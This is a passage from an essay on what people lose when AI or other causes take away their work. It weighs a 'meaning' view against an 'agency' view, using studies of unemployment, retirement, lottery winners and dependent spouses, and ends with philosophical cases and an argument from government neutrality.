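Financial strain is a poor measure of agency. Questionnaires ask how hard it is to make ends meet, so a woman whose father pays all her bills would report no strain, even if he could stop paying tomorrow. A man who lives frugally on a small but guaranteed pension might report some strain, although nobody has power over his income. On the agency view, the man has more of what matters.

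The tests therefore compare the latent benefits with money, but the agency view is about what people lose apart from money. Measuring control directly would test that view more closely. Creed and Bartrum did this in a 2008 study of whether people's sense of personal control links the strains of unemployment to their well-being.

Other studies connect long unemployment with a loss of control. *Unemployment stress* (1986) compared employed people with people who had been out of work for different lengths of time. The unemployed people had higher levels of stress hormones in their urine and did worse on behavioural tests. The paper described a two-phase reaction in which people first fight to regain control and later give up. Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *Long-term unemployment leads to disengagement and apathy*, reports newer research linking long unemployment to a weaker sense of personal control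 and to social withdrawal. This looks rather like Marienthal, where the villagers had plenty of time and did little with it. Jahoda thought they needed a timetable, but they may have stopped trying because nothing they did made any difference.

Perhaps the most revealing test is a small study that Fryer and McKenna published in 1987, comparing two groups of out-of-work engineering workers. The employer had laid off one group for a fixed period and made the other redundant. The redundant workers were as distressed as unemployed people usually are, and they drifted into boredom. The temporarily laid-off workers were at least as healthy psychologically as similar people still in work, and they used the time for leisure and jobs around the house. Fryer and McKenna's explanation was that these men could plan because they knew when they would go back.

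This is difficult for Jahoda to explain, because both groups had lost the factory's timetable and daily activity. But a defender of the meaning view could reply that the men on temporary leave were still engineers with jobs to return to, so they had kept their status and their reason to be proud of their skill. The study separates the effects of insecurity from those of idleness, but not from those of losing an occupation.

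All these studies also measure how much control or security people feel they have, which may differ from how much they really have. Questionnaires can show whether feeling secure protects people's mental health, but not whether their incomes are secure.

Fryer later lost confidence in this kind of research. In *Work and 'the crafting of individual identities' from a critical standpoint* (2014), Fryer and Stambe argue that unemployment and mental ill-health are two parts of a system that serves employers and shareholders, rather than a separate cause and effect. They think psychologists who study why some unemployed people cope better than others turn a political problem into a personal one. Few economists would accept the whole argument, but it addresses who benefits when people are afraid of losing their jobs, which no survey of individuals can measure.

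### Whether these tests measure meaning

The tests also measure meaning incompletely. They cover collective purpose, the feeling of being useful and part of a shared effort, but people can find meaning in other ways. A translator who works alone for years on a novel she loves might score low on collective purpose. The scales don't measure whether she is achieving anything difficult or whether the novel is any good.

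Competence, the sense of being good at something, probably matters too, and Paul and colleagues suggest adding it to Jahoda's list of latent benefits. In a study that began with 1,061 people and interviewed them in six rounds, Zechmann and Paul found that unemployed people felt more competent when they found new jobs, and that this change affected their mental health. People who found jobs also gained more of the other benefits and became less distressed.

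Most of the studies in the two meta-analyses, like the German survey, questioned people only once. This makes it harder to tell what causes what than if they had followed the same people over time. Depression may make people see their lives as pointless and their finances as hopeless, in which case the calculations would wrongly attribute harm caused by depression to lost purpose and lost income. Workplace closures provide much better evidence of cause, but studies of them seldom measure what people lost besides the job.

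#### Status and shame

Status is hard to assign to either view. On the meaning view, a recognised place among others is part of what people lose, but respect also affects whether officials and employers listen to someone, and so how much control they have. Status may also matter simply because people look down on the unemployed.

Sage (2017), in *Reversing the Negative Experience of Unemployment*, discusses the sociologist Douglas Ezzy's theory that unemployment hurts mainly because people go from the valued role of worker to one that others despise. Sage interviewed 12 people who were or had been on British programmes for the unemployed, and concluded that Jahoda, Fryer and Ezzy each described a real loss. Twelve people are too few to show which loss is greatest, and the organisation that ran one of the programmes chose seven of them, but his conclusion is consistent with the larger studies.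 He also cites research showing that unemployment hurt Swedish women more than Irish women, perhaps because Swedish women's identities were more closely tied to paid work.

Paul and colleagues found that retired people lacked the latent benefits almost as much as unemployed people did, and had even less social contact, but had much more status and fewer money worries. If lacking the latent benefits were enough to make people miserable, most retired people would be miserable, but those who chose to retire generally are not. This is strong evidence against Jahoda's claim that everyone needs what a job provides. It does not show whether retired people do better because they have enough money, because others respect them, or because they chose to stop working.

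### If the income were replaced

Jahoda's and Fryer's theories make different predictions about people who lose their jobs but keep their full income. If Jahoda is right, most of the harm would remain, because a payment doesn't provide a timetable, colleagues or a reason to get up. If Fryer is right, much of the harm would disappear, as long as people could rely on the payment when making plans.

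The six benefits explain part of the gap in mental health, and the figures from Paul and colleagues suggest that replacing income would remove roughly a third of that part. It might remove more, because a lack of money makes other things worse. Chan and colleagues report that unemployed Europeans do not necessarily see less of friends and family, and that those who drop out of clubs and outings seem to do so largely for financial reasons. Some of the lost status may also come from being poor. But the loss of purpose would remain, and probably much of the loss of status and routine. A defender of the meaning view would expect people to miss these things.

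This is moderate support for the meaning view, at least as an account of how people would feel. It is weaker than it looks because the researchers used money as their only measure of agency. Once we assume that the money has been replaced, the only benefits left in these studies are those on Jahoda's list, so they would account for any remaining harm even if losing control hurt people more.

Another limit of the surveys is that they are about people who might still find a job. The dismissed translator who lives on a state payment would probably be less distressed than an unemployed neighbour on a small benefit, but she would probably miss being useful. These studies don't show how she would feel if she knew that no employer would ever need her again and that her income depended on a yearly vote.

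## Retirees, lottery winners and dependent spouses: what choice changes

Most unemployed people need another job, so their experience is a poor guide to life without work when the lost income is replaced. Pensioners, lottery winners and people whose partners support them can often live without a wage. In a September 2026 review, Chan and colleagues compared these groups with the unemployed and concluded that people can do well without paid work, but that whether they chose to stop matters a great deal.

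The four researchers searched five academic databases, followed citations in important studies, and then searched again for groups they had missed. They preferred studies that pooled earlier results, followed the same people for years, or used events that people can't bring about themselves, such as factory closures and lottery draws. They used their own judgement about what to include, so another team might have chosen differently, and they do not claim to have covered any one question completely. Unlike a meta-analysis, a review of this kind does not produce an average effect.

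Chan and colleagues argue that three things decide how people fare without a job. The first is choice, both about leaving work and about life afterwards. The second is whether people can get what a job provides, such as routine and purpose, from something else. The third is the society around them, including its safety net and its norm to work, meaning the expectation that able adults hold a job and disapproval of those who don't. Chan and colleagues infer that policies that only hand out money, such as a basic income, are "valuable but highly insufficient". But they left out trials of basic income, partly because most participants still needed to work, so this conclusion rests on other groups.

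### Retirement

Most people take retirement well. In large American surveys, over 90% of retired people say they are satisfied with their lives. The psychologist Mo Wang followed people through retirement and found that about 70% kept much the same well-being, about 25% dipped and then recovered, and about 5% improved steadily, often because they had left an unhappy situation. He found no group whose well-being fell permanently. But the study included only people who lived for about eight years after retiring, and those who fared worst may have died sooner.

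Between 20% and 30% of retired people say they had no real choice about retiring, for example because they fell ill, lost their jobs or had to look after a relative. They report worse physical and mental health than people who retired voluntarily, and their well-being declines much as unemployed people's does. This contrast is the main evidence that choice matters.

Poor health could explain much of the gap between people who chose to retire and people who were forced to. A man who retires because his heart is failing would probably be unhappy about his health even if he had chosen the date. The studies Chan and colleagues cite still find a gap after adjusting for health, income, type of job and events such as bereavement, which makes this explanation less likely. But researchers can adjust only for what they have measured. They also rely on people's own accounts of why they retired, and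 someone who is depressed may come to feel that her employer pushed her out, even though she accepted a redundancy package.

Bad jobs are a less likely explanation for the gap. People in hard, badly paid jobs may well have less say over when they retire, but they also have more to gain from leaving. That should narrow the gap, unless the same jobs have damaged their health or left them with small pensions.

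Choice may also matter because of what people choose. People who retire to pursue an interest or spend time with their family do not suffer the steep declines in mental health found among those who leave because of illness or pressure from an employer. Chan and colleagues treat the reason for retiring as a sign of how much control someone had, but it is also a sign of whether they had something they wanted to do next. The translator who accepts full pay for life because she wants to write a novel has both a choice and a purpose, while the one whose firm dismisses her may have neither. So the difference between the two groups of retirees fits the meaning view as well as the agency view.

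Retirement may harm people in a way they do not notice. Rohwedder and Willis compared countries with different pension rules and found that early retirement reduces cognitive ability, and later studies in the United States and Britain had similar results. A retiree could be free, cheerful and busy with her grandchildren while her memory declined faster than it would have if she had kept working.

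#### Whether retirement takes away purpose

A 2002 meta-analysis of 2,858 people found that retired people had a weaker sense of purpose than others. *What Is the Purpose in Retiring?* (Best and Hill, 2020) found that among 558 people in Hawaii, who were about 60 on average, those who had retired completely reported less purpose than those still working, but those who had partly retired did not. Perhaps a few hours of work are enough to keep a sense of purpose, or perhaps people who have lost interest in things are more likely to stop working completely.

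Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans (2021), in *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life*, separate these explanations by using the ages at which Americans become eligible for a state pension. They can claim a reduced pension at 62 and a full one between 65 and 67, depending on when they were born. Many people retire at these ages, and little else in their lives changes abruptly then, so if their sense of purpose shifts more than ageing alone would predict, retirement is probably the cause. Among the 8,113 people they followed, sense of purpose rose. The rise came mostly from people of lower social status who had left jobs that dissatisfied them.

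This is good evidence that not everyone loses purpose when they leave a job. But the people studied retired because a pension had become available, and the researchers excluded anyone who had been unemployed, disabled or out of the labour force during the study. Everyone whose gain they measured therefore had a secure income and some say over when to leave. The result also applies more to warehouse workers than to translators, who are closer to the kind of worker AI now threatens.

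People who are strongly attached to their careers seem to find retirement harder. Hills (2026), in *The AI jobs crisis is a retirement crisis arriving decades early*, cites a Swedish study in which retired people whose self-esteem had depended on doing well at work were more prone to depression. He also cites a study of more than 3,000 retired people in China in which former leaders of state work units were more depressed than their peers. Hills, a former president of The Washington Post, attributes this to the loss of an identity. But the Chinese leaders had also lost authority over other people, so a loss of power or status could explain their depression equally well.

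Interviews with people who find retirement hard give a similar picture. *On Old Age*, an article about agency and meaning in later life, describes Oliver Robinson and Alexander Stell's interviews with 57 people who had been through a crisis in their sixties. Perhaps the most common complaint was a sense of purposelessness after leaving full-time work. One person missed "your routines, your friends", which are similar to Jahoda's latent benefits. But the interviewers had looked for people in crisis, so the interviews can't show how common such a loss is.

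#### Volunteering

Studies of older people suggest that Jahoda was too pessimistic when she doubted that voluntary work could replace a job. According to Chan and colleagues, older people who volunteer have better health, more purpose and greater life satisfaction. The benefits appear at one hour a week, and time beyond two hours adds little. People gain more when they do a variety of things and others appreciate them.

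Healthy, sociable people are more likely to volunteer, so some of these apparent benefits may be causes of volunteering rather than effects. The low threshold is also a little suspicious, since one hour a week seems too short to give anyone a timetable or an identity. If the effect is real, feeling useful to somebody probably matters more than keeping busy, which would support the meaning view over the parts of Jahoda's theory about routine.

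Being needed by relatives can also be a burden. Grandparents who babysit now and then tend to have better mental health, but those who raise their grandchildren are often under strain, especially grandfathers. Many of these caregivers probably have little choice, so their strain fits the agency view, but it doesn't prove that view because the work is also hard.

### Lottery winners

In studies of American and Swedish lottery winners, between 85% and 89% kept working. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign of how much people value work apart from the money.

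The studies are less impressive than the percentage. Arvey, Harpaz and Liao, in *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners*, surveyed winners in Ohio and Iowa, but only 16% of those who received the questionnaire answered it. Of the 117 people they could analyse, 100 had kept working. The average prize was $3.63 million in 1999 dollars, but prizes ranged from $23,000, which is too little to retire on, to $31.8 million. The Swedish prizes averaged just under $400,000 in today's money. At a 4% return, that would pay about $16,000 a year, much less than a normal wage.

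Winners of larger prizes were more likely to quit. In a 1978 study that Arvey and colleagues cite, the sociologist H. Roy Kaplan reported that nearly 80% of people who had won a million dollars stopped working, compared with about 25% of those who had won $50,000. His later research found that only 11% of winners quit. These figures don't reliably show what most people would do with enough money to live on for life.

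Arvey and colleagues asked lottery winners how central work was to their lives, using statements such as "Life is worth living only when people get absorbed in work". Those who agreed more strongly were less likely to quit, and the pattern was strongest among winners of the largest prizes, who could most easily afford to stop. This supports the meaning view, but the winners were surveyed only after the win, so those who had stayed in their jobs may have persuaded themselves that work mattered to them.

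Many winners who keep their jobs use the money to change how they work. Furaker and Hedenus (2009), in *Gambling Windfall Decisions*, found that fewer than 12% of Swedish winners quit, but about 24% took unpaid full-time leave and 16% cut their hours. The other 62% did none of these things. Chan and colleagues report that winners spend about 11% of their unearned income on working less over their lifetimes.

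Both views can explain why some lottery winners keep working. On the meaning view, work gives them something money can't buy. On the agency view, the prize lets them refuse work, and a job is far more bearable when the worker can quit or take a month off. Neither explanation has to be right, because a winner who keeps her job also keeps her salary. Most of the workers in Jacobs's survey said they would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income equal to their pay, but that offer required them to quit. A winner can have both the prize and the salary, so she may stay for the extra money, or because her friends are working during the day.

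To separate the two views, researchers would need to study lottery winners who lost jobs they wanted to keep. Their winnings would be secure, so if they were as unhappy as other dismissed workers, an insecure income could not be the reason.

### Mothers at home and dependent spouses

Mothers who stay at home show more clearly than lottery winners that the same situation can suit one person and harm another. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which the best predictor of mothers' well-being was whether their situation matched their wishes. Mothers at home who wanted a job fared worst, even compared with mothers who worked because they needed the money but would rather have been at home.

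The match between wishes and situation supports the view that choice matters. But the mothers who worked reluctantly had not got what they wanted either. If frustrated choice explained everything, they should have been about as unhappy as the mothers at home who wanted a job. Having a job seems to have protected the reluctant workers, perhaps through company, purpose, status or a wage of their own. A mother at home may also want a job because her days feel empty, in which case a lack of meaning came before any lack of control.

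Having no income of one's own has effects that depend less on how a person feels about her situation. Chan and colleagues cite research showing that women with jobs are more able to leave unhappy marriages, while a job does not make a satisfied wife more likely to leave. Having her own income gives a wife the power to refuse, which may matter a great deal if she wants to leave. Some women may look for a job because they already plan to leave, which would make the effect of having a job look larger than it is.

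Giving up paid work can also hurt people decades later. When couples divorce after the age of 50, the woman's standard of living falls by 45% on average and the man's by 21%, partly because many women gave up paid work to raise children and can't easily go back. Each year at home may have been a free and good choice, but together those years left the woman with fewer choices when the marriage ended. The Gulf states' cuts to subsidies exposed whole populations to a similar risk.

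Men who depend entirely on their wives' earnings are more distressed than men who earn about half of the household's income. The cause could be loss of control, or embarrassment, since many people still expect a husband to earn. A German study of unemployment points towards embarrassment. Losing a job made both sexes much less satisfied, but living with a partner made the drop worse for men and milder for women. If the problem were simply depending on a partner's money, living with a partner should have made the drop worse for women too.

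### The norm to work

Shame is a third explanation for why people without jobs are unhappy, after lost purpose and lost control. Chan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 29 studies in which unemployment did more harm in countries with a stronger norm to work.

Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb tested this explanation in *Changing Identity* (2011) by following people into retirement. They drew on the proposal by the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton that people's well-being depends partly on meeting what others expect of their social group. Others expect a man of 58 to have a job, but not once he is a pensioner. If unemployment hurts because it breaks this norm, an unemployed man should feel better as soon as he becomes a pensioner, even if he spends his days the same way.

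They used yearly interviews from a German survey between 1984 and 2009, in which people rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10.

| Situation before retiring | People | Satisfaction in the last year before retiring | Satisfaction in the first year of retirement | Change in income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 2,115 | 7.17 | 7.16 | −3.3% |
| Unemployed for at least two years | 696 | 6.12 | 6.47 | +6.2% |

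Chan and colleagues describe the unemployed group's income as essentially unchanged, though it rose by 6%. Hetschko and colleagues adjusted for income, health and family changes and still found a clear gain. The gain was largest among men, at about 0.4 points compared with similar men retiring from jobs, while women who had not been unemployed earlier in their lives gained almost nothing. We should expect this if people judge men more harshly than women for not working.

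Many of these people had no choice about retiring. German law required unemployed people on means-tested benefits to take their pensions as soon as they qualified, and Hetschko and colleagues suspect that most of their sample had to follow such rules. They also report that the gain was even larger among people whose retirement was imposed from outside. This counts against the view that choosing to leave matters most. These people became more satisfied when someone else made the decision, apparently because it moved them from a despised position to a respectable one. However, they had come to accept retirement, since the economists counted only people who did not intend to work again.

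#### Whether the pension brings security instead

Defenders of the agency view can offer another explanation. An unemployed man on benefits may have to apply for jobs he does not want, justify himself to officials and live with uncertainty about the next year. A pensioner faces none of this. The German data give this explanation some support, because people who had been looking for work gained about 0.4 points more on retiring than those who had not, although that estimate is uncertain. For many years, though, unemployed people over 58 could draw benefits without having to accept job offers, so they were already under much less pressure.

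Other evidence points to insecurity. People who have been unemployed often stay less satisfied after finding new jobs, and Knabe and Rätzel traced this to fear of losing a job again. In the German survey, the last spell of unemployment had no lasting effect on people's satisfaction once they had retired, when they no longer had to fear losing a job.

Hetschko and colleagues go too far when they conclude, from the fact that pensioners recover without gaining a timetable or company, that the norm is "solely responsible" for the lasting harm. The 258 unemployed people who were also observed while they still had jobs rated their lives at 6.31 in work, 6.25 while unemployed and 6.61 in retirement. On these simple averages, they lost little by becoming unemployed, and shame at not working can't explain why they were happier in retirement than in work. Their last jobs may have been bad, or they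 may have known they were about to lose them.

*Why life gets better after age 50, for some* (van de Kraats, Galama and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to separating shame from security. It looks at men aged 50 to 62 in ten European countries who had no pension and hardly any work. The study uses differences between countries and birth years in the earliest age at which people can draw a pension. When a group of men reaches that age, their friends and former colleagues start to retire. The study tests whether unemployed men who did not start to draw a pension themselves felt better simply because fewer men of their age were working.

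The share of these men with signs of depression fell by about 23 percentage points after they reached the pension age, or 15 points with a different comparison group. Widowhood, by comparison, is associated with a rise of about 10 points. The men also became more likely to describe themselves as retired, though they had no pension. Men with jobs did not benefit. Neither did men with disabilities, who are not expected to work, or women, who were less likely to have jobs in these generations.

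Passing the pension age may also give a man an option that the agency view values, that of claiming a pension if he needs it. The researchers checked whether more generous benefits, the approach of a secure pension or the company of newly retired friends could explain the improvement, and found no support for any of them. The effect grew as more of the men's peers retired, which fits an explanation based on the norm better than one based on a right acquired on a single birthday. But the size of the effect is hard to believe. The estimated fall in depression four or five years after the pension age was about 37 points, while the gap between unemployed and employed men at 50 was only about 20.

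Unemployment also hurts less where it is common. Studies in Britain, Germany, Australia and South Africa found that the gap in well-being between people with and without jobs narrows as regional unemployment rises. In Britain, unemployed people suffer less if their partner or the other adults in their household are also out of work. A lack of purpose or control does not easily explain this, because high unemployment gives people no more to do and makes it harder to find a job. But displaced Danish men were more likely to die where unemployment was high. People who still have jobs can also become less happy as unemployment rises, perhaps because they fear losing them.

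The meaning view can explain some of these findings, since it counts a recognised place among others as part of meaning. But an unemployed man does not become more useful when his neighbours retire. If his depression lifts anyway, then at least for men like him, being useful matters less than not being looked down on. The agency view is harder to reconcile with these findings, unless greater respect also brings a man more influence.

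### How far these people resemble workers displaced by AI

Hills treats AI job loss as an early retirement, and argues that "the psychological mechanism is the same" whether a role ends through retirement, redundancy or automation. The difference between willing and unwilling retirement makes this doubtful, as does the respect that pensioners enjoy. Chan and colleagues note that many people see retirement as a reward earned through years of work. A lorry driver who loses his job after thirty years might claim this reward early, but a 23-year-old graduate whom no firm will hire has no years of work to point to. In the United States, the fall in hiring that may be due to AI has so far affected workers aged 22 to 25.

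Lottery winners resemble displaced workers even less. A winner owns her money outright and can go back to work if she gets bored. Dependent spouses are a closer match in one way, because they rely on somebody else's income, which could stop. But a wife may have a legal claim to a share of the household's assets, and she can look for a job or another partner. If AI had made her labour worthless and the state were her only source of income, she could not escape that dependence by finding a job or another partner.

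The studies of regional unemployment support the idea that job loss is less shameful when it is common. But they cover places where most adults still had jobs, so we cannot use them to predict how far or how fast the norm to work would weaken if AI displaced most workers.

None of these groups can test the collective form of the agency view, because they live in societies that still need other people's labour. Pensioners' satisfaction is good evidence that a person can live happily without a job, but it doesn't show what a society would decide it owes people whose work it no longer needs.

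## Whether meaning depends on control or control on meaning

A retired woman with a safe pension who looks after her grandson twice a week has both control and purpose, so we can't tell from her contentment which matters more. Perhaps nobody can have one without the other. If people need control over their lives to find them meaningful, a government that protected their control would also do much to protect meaning. But if control is useless to people with no aims, the government would have to attend to their aims first.

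### Whether meaning needs control

The best-known psychological argument that meaning depends on control comes from self-determination theory. In *Self-Determination Theory and the Facilitation of Intrinsic Motivation, Social Development, and Well-Being*, Ryan and Deci propose that everyone has three basic psychological needs. Competence is feeling good at what one does, relatedness is feeling close to other people, and autonomy is feeling that one's actions are one's own. They compare these needs to food and water, because plenty of one does not make up for a lack of another. If they are right, someone who never feels that their actions are their own will fare badly, however useful and well liked they are.

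Some measures of purpose already include control, so anyone who uses them to find out whether purpose needs control is assuming part of the answer. Crumbaugh and Maholick's Purpose in Life test, for example, has twenty items, each scored from 1 to 7. In the version on the Johns Hopkins Medicine website (2020), one item runs from "out of my control" to "in my control", and another asks how free people are to make their own choices. According to *Purpose in Life in Older Adults*, a systematic review, a total above 112 indicates a definite purpose. A woman who gave every item a 6 would score 120 and pass that threshold, but if she gave the two items about freedom and control a 1, she would score 110 and miss it.

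Better studies measure the two separately. Martela, Ryan and Steger (2017), in *Meaningfulness as Satisfaction of Autonomy, Competence, Relatedness, and Beneficence*, asked 332 people how far they agreed with statements such as "My life has a clear sense of purpose", and also measured their autonomy, competence, relatedness and beneficence, the sense of doing other people good. Autonomy had the strongest link with meaning. When all four were considered together, autonomy had a weight of 0.35, competence 0.29, beneficence 0.16 and relatedness 0.11. The four explained 61% of the variation in how meaningful people found their lives.

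These people answered only once, so the ones who already found life meaningful may have felt freer as a result. *What makes work meaningful* addresses this problem by surveying Chilean workers three times. Autonomy and beneficence predicted how meaningful the workers later found their jobs, even after allowing for how meaningful they had found them at the start. But only 148 of the original 631 workers answered the third survey. Martela and colleagues also mention two earlier studies that included all three needs. In one, only competence independently predicted meaning, while in the other both competence and relatedness did.

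Even a solid link would support the agency view less than it seems to, because these psychologists do not mean by autonomy what political philosophers mean by control. One of the statements they use is "I feel my choices express who I really am". A woman could fully agree with this while living on money that her brother could stop tomorrow. Ryan and Deci (2022), in *Self-Determination Theory*, separate autonomy from independence and write that people can be "autonomously dependent on their partners". Their research gives good reason to think that people need to endorse the lives they lead, but much less reason to think that they need the power to refuse, or that unused power over them does any harm. Threats and close supervision reduce motivation in their experiments, but a payer who never threatens anyone might not.

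Other questionnaires suggest that feeling in control and finding life meaningful are different things. *Positive Orientation*, a study of happiness, describes a questionnaire in which people's answers about controlling their lives usually correlate with their answers about seeking goals and accepting death. Their answers about purpose correlate with their answers about whether life makes sense.

Philosophers have a version of the argument that doesn't depend on questionnaires. Scripter discusses Samuel Mortimer's theory that work becomes meaningful when the worker commits herself to it, so that meaningful work is "something made, not found". If Mortimer is right, nobody can simply give a displaced worker a purpose, because she has to commit to it herself. Scripter objects that commitment is not always a matter of will. He draws on Harry Frankfurt's idea that a person's will can constrain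 itself, which is why a mother may be unable to stop caring about her son. She didn't choose him, yet her life may centre on him. Meaning therefore seems to require embracing a project but not choosing it.

### Whether control needs meaning

The power to choose helps people get what they want, so having more options may not help someone who wants nothing. If Bernard Williams is right about ground projects, someone who has none would have little use for control.

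The idle days of the unemployed villagers of Marienthal are ambiguous evidence for this. According to Ryan and Deci, people may stop trying because they don't value the activity, don't feel able to do it, or don't expect it to achieve anything. Only the first is clearly a lack of meaning. The last is close to a lack of control, and a man who has sent off two hundred job applications without a reply has good reason to expect nothing from another.

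People can also achieve their aims and be little better off. Ryan and Deci report that people who had attained goals such as friendship and personal growth had higher well-being, but people who had attained wealth or fame did not. These are correlations, and what a goal means to people varies between cultures. Still, they suggest that being able to achieve one's goals is not enough if they are the wrong goals.

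More options can also bring new demands. Marinescu points to Stevenson's finding that women's life satisfaction fell over several decades while their economic position improved. Mothers with jobs and mothers at home both became less satisfied, and Marinescu suspects the cause is a new expectation that women should have both a successful career and a successful family. This is a reason not to judge how well people's lives are going by the options they have, but it doesn't justify taking options away, since a woman may prefer making a demanding choice to having someone else make it for her.

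### Cases that separate the two

#### The contented servant

A housekeeper has run a country doctor's home for thirty years. The doctor treats poor patients for free, and she rightly believes that he could not do it without her. She has no savings, no contract and nowhere else to go, but he would never dismiss her. Although she has almost no control over her life, it seems meaningful on any of the usual theories, because she loves her work and it does a lot of good.

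She is a strong example against the idea that meaning needs control. She even has autonomy in Ryan and Deci's sense, because she does her work gladly. A defender of the agency view can answer that she still lacks something important, because if the doctor died and his nephew sold the house, she would lose her home, her income and her purpose in the same week.

He could add that people who let others decide what is worth doing may find that they have served a bad cause. In Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, the butler Stevens devotes his best years to Lord Darlington, trusting that Darlington is doing important work. Darlington turns out to have been helping Nazi Germany, and Stevens reflects that he cannot even say he made his own mistakes. But free people also give their lives to bad causes, so the point about the nephew is better. It shows only that the housekeeper's meaningful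 life is insecure.

#### The rich heir

A 30-year-old heir has £200 million in safe investments. He can live anywhere and say no to anyone, but he cares about nothing in particular. He starts a film company and closes it, then buys a vineyard and never visits it. Unlike the housekeeper, whose life has meaning without control, he shows that a person can have control and still lead an empty life.

Defenders of the agency view usually reply that the heir could find a purpose tomorrow, while the housekeeper could not make herself independent however hard she tried. This difference is real but may be smaller than it looks. If Frankfurt is right that people can't care about things at will, the heir may be no more able to choose a purpose than to choose to fall in love.

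Alternatively, the defender could deny that the heir has full agency. Agency includes the power to set aims, and a man who can't bring himself to want anything seems to lack that power. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the two views more alike than they appeared. If agency includes the ability to care about something, then much of what proponents of the meaning view want to protect is already part of agency.

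#### Compulsory national service

In a hypothetical country, every nineteen-year-old must spend a year caring for old people. One young man resents going and hates the first few months, but ten years later he calls it the most worthwhile year of his life. He didn't choose to go, so the meaning he found can't have come from choosing it.

Self-determination theory describes how such a change could happen. A conscript may at first obey only to avoid a fine. Later he may work hard because he would feel guilty if he didn't, then because he sees that the old people need him, and finally because caring for others has become part of who he is. People can start at any of these stages, and many never reach the last. In a 1994 laboratory experiment that Ryan and Deci describe, people came to accept an uninteresting task more fully when the experimenters gave them a good reason for it and supported their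 autonomy. Under more controlling conditions they accepted it less, and mostly out of guilt. So a service that explained why the work mattered and let conscripts choose between placements would probably give more of them a purpose than one run like a punishment.

A defender of the agency view can say that the young man's gratitude doesn't justify conscripting him, because nobody knew in advance that he would feel it. Other conscripts lost a year that they never came to value. The reply is that children don't choose to go to school either, and most adults are glad that somebody made them. That is fair, but the people AI displaces would be adults. A government that conscripted the 45-year-old translator into a care home for her own good would need a much better reason than it needs to send a child to school.

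#### The translator whose work nobody reads

In one version of the translator's story, her employer gives her a job translating texts that nobody reads. This case tests the two views best if she knows that nobody reads them and can leave at any time on full pay. She then has as much control as the woman who accepted her firm's offer to stop working. If the job still seems humiliating, the reason could be that the work is useless, but not that she lacks control. Gans's radiologist is in a similar position, because a better machine makes her work feel less worthwhile without making it harder for her to resign.

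If the translator doesn't know that her work does no good, she will feel useful, and on a subjective theory of meaning she lacks nothing. Both views can still explain why her employer is treating her badly. Her work is useless, and she can't make an informed choice about whether to stay because she doesn't know what she would be leaving.

In the version where the translator knows, a defender of the agency view can reply that she is free to find something better. That is a good reply if something better exists. If no reader anywhere needs a human translator, she can leave the humiliating post but can't get back what she had before it.

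### The argument from neutrality

Someone could accept everything in favour of meaning and still think that governments should concern themselves with agency. The argument goes like this:

1. People disagree, often reasonably, about what makes a life worthwhile.
2. A government acts on behalf of all of them, so it should not use their taxes or its power to favour one answer.
3. Control over one's own life is useful to people whatever their purposes are.
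4. So a government should protect people's control and leave their purposes to them.

The second step has a long history in liberal political philosophy. Ronald Dworkin, for instance, thought a government should stay as neutral as possible about what makes a life good. Van Parijs's definition of real freedom follows the same idea, since it counts whatever people might want to do without ranking their wishes.

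The argument does not imply that control matters more than meaning. Many people want the government to keep out of religion because they believe religion is the most important thing in life.

#### No policy is neutral about work

Critics can reply that governments already take sides. A benefits office that makes claimants apply for jobs treats a job as better than gardening. A government that pays everyone the same whatever they do treats the two alike, but many taxpayers would see that as taking the gardener's side. Spencer (2026), in *Envisioning the Future of Work*, compares mainstream economists, who hope to use AI to raise growth and well-being, with "post-work" writers, who want to move beyond paid work. He argues that ideas about work shape what both groups consider a better future.

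Defenders of neutrality can accept that every policy helps some ways of life more than others. A road helps drivers more than walkers, even if the government that built it had no view on which is better. They object to policies whose justification depends on one way of life being better. By this standard, a basic income could be neutral if its purpose were to let people refuse bad job offers, but a job scheme meant to save people from idleness could not. The distinction is useful, though governments usually have several reasons for a policy and are not always honest about them.

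#### Choice needs worthwhile options

The heir's case suggests another reply. Joseph Raz, a philosopher who rejected neutrality, argued that people can live autonomously only if they have an adequate range of valuable options. A choice among a thousand television channels is not enough. Many of the best options also require other people. A woman with a secure income still can't sing in a choir if there isn't one to join. If employers no longer bring people together, someone else may have to.

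A government that funds choirs has to decide that choirs are worth funding. It could reduce this problem by supporting many kinds of activity and letting people choose among them. Chan and colleagues recommend something like this, because some people thrive when they organise their own time while others want the structure of a job. Such a policy fits easily with the agency view, provided that people can turn down every option and still have an income.

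Marinescu would go further and give people incentives to take part, but this could backfire. Ryan and Deci cite a meta-analysis which found that people become less interested in an activity for its own sake when they expect a reward, although other psychologists dispute this. Ryan and Deci add that their theory applies only to activities people already find interesting. A salary might therefore make a woman who loves running a village choir enjoy it less, but it would be unlikely to have that effect on people who pick up litter.

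#### People in shock may need someone to offer them a role

The neutrality argument rests on the assumption that adults know what they want, or can work it out if others leave them alone. A driver whose whole occupation has just disappeared may not be able to. Scripter quotes the economist Daron Acemoglu, who thinks it would be imprudent to assume that a large part of the current generation could "adapt seamlessly to a workless future without losing social meaning". A widow's friends usually invite her to dinner, and some time later ask for her help with something, without first asking what new purpose she would like.

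Offering the driver a role is much easier to defend than assigning him one, because an offer adds an option he can refuse. It stops being an offer if his payment depends on accepting it, or if refusing would make him look lazy to his neighbours. A defender of neutrality can therefore support offering roles to people in shock without claiming that anyone ought to want them.

### Adapted preferences

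Cholbi argues that people want jobs because their societies gave them little else to want. The wish for control may also come from upbringing. Chan and colleagues cite a study of European countries in which unemployment harmed well-being more where the culture was more individualistic, perhaps because people there had learned to see dependence as a failure. If upbringing discredits the wish for a job, it seems to discredit the wish for independence too.

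Ryan and Deci would answer that the need for autonomy is universal. They report that in Korean and American samples, autonomy was more strongly associated with collectivist attitudes than with individualist ones. But this finding again concerns whether people feel their actions are their own, which a devoted member of a strict religious order might feel every day. Howard and Slemp (2026) also list the universality of the three needs among the claims that researchers could examine further with large datasets.

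The charge also causes trouble for anyone who uses it. If a defender of the agency view says that thirty years of service taught the housekeeper not to want what she couldn't have, he has to explain how he knows she would be better off wanting it. This sounds much like choosing her purposes for her, which the argument from neutrality rules out. A defender of the meaning view has the same problem with a man who says he is perfectly happy playing computer games all day on a basic income.

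People's preferences are probably better evidence after they have tried both ways of living than after they have tried only one. They are still imperfect evidence, because trying a way of life changes people. The conscript who came to love caring for old people can tell us what the year was like, but the year also changed what he wants.

### Four positions on which comes first

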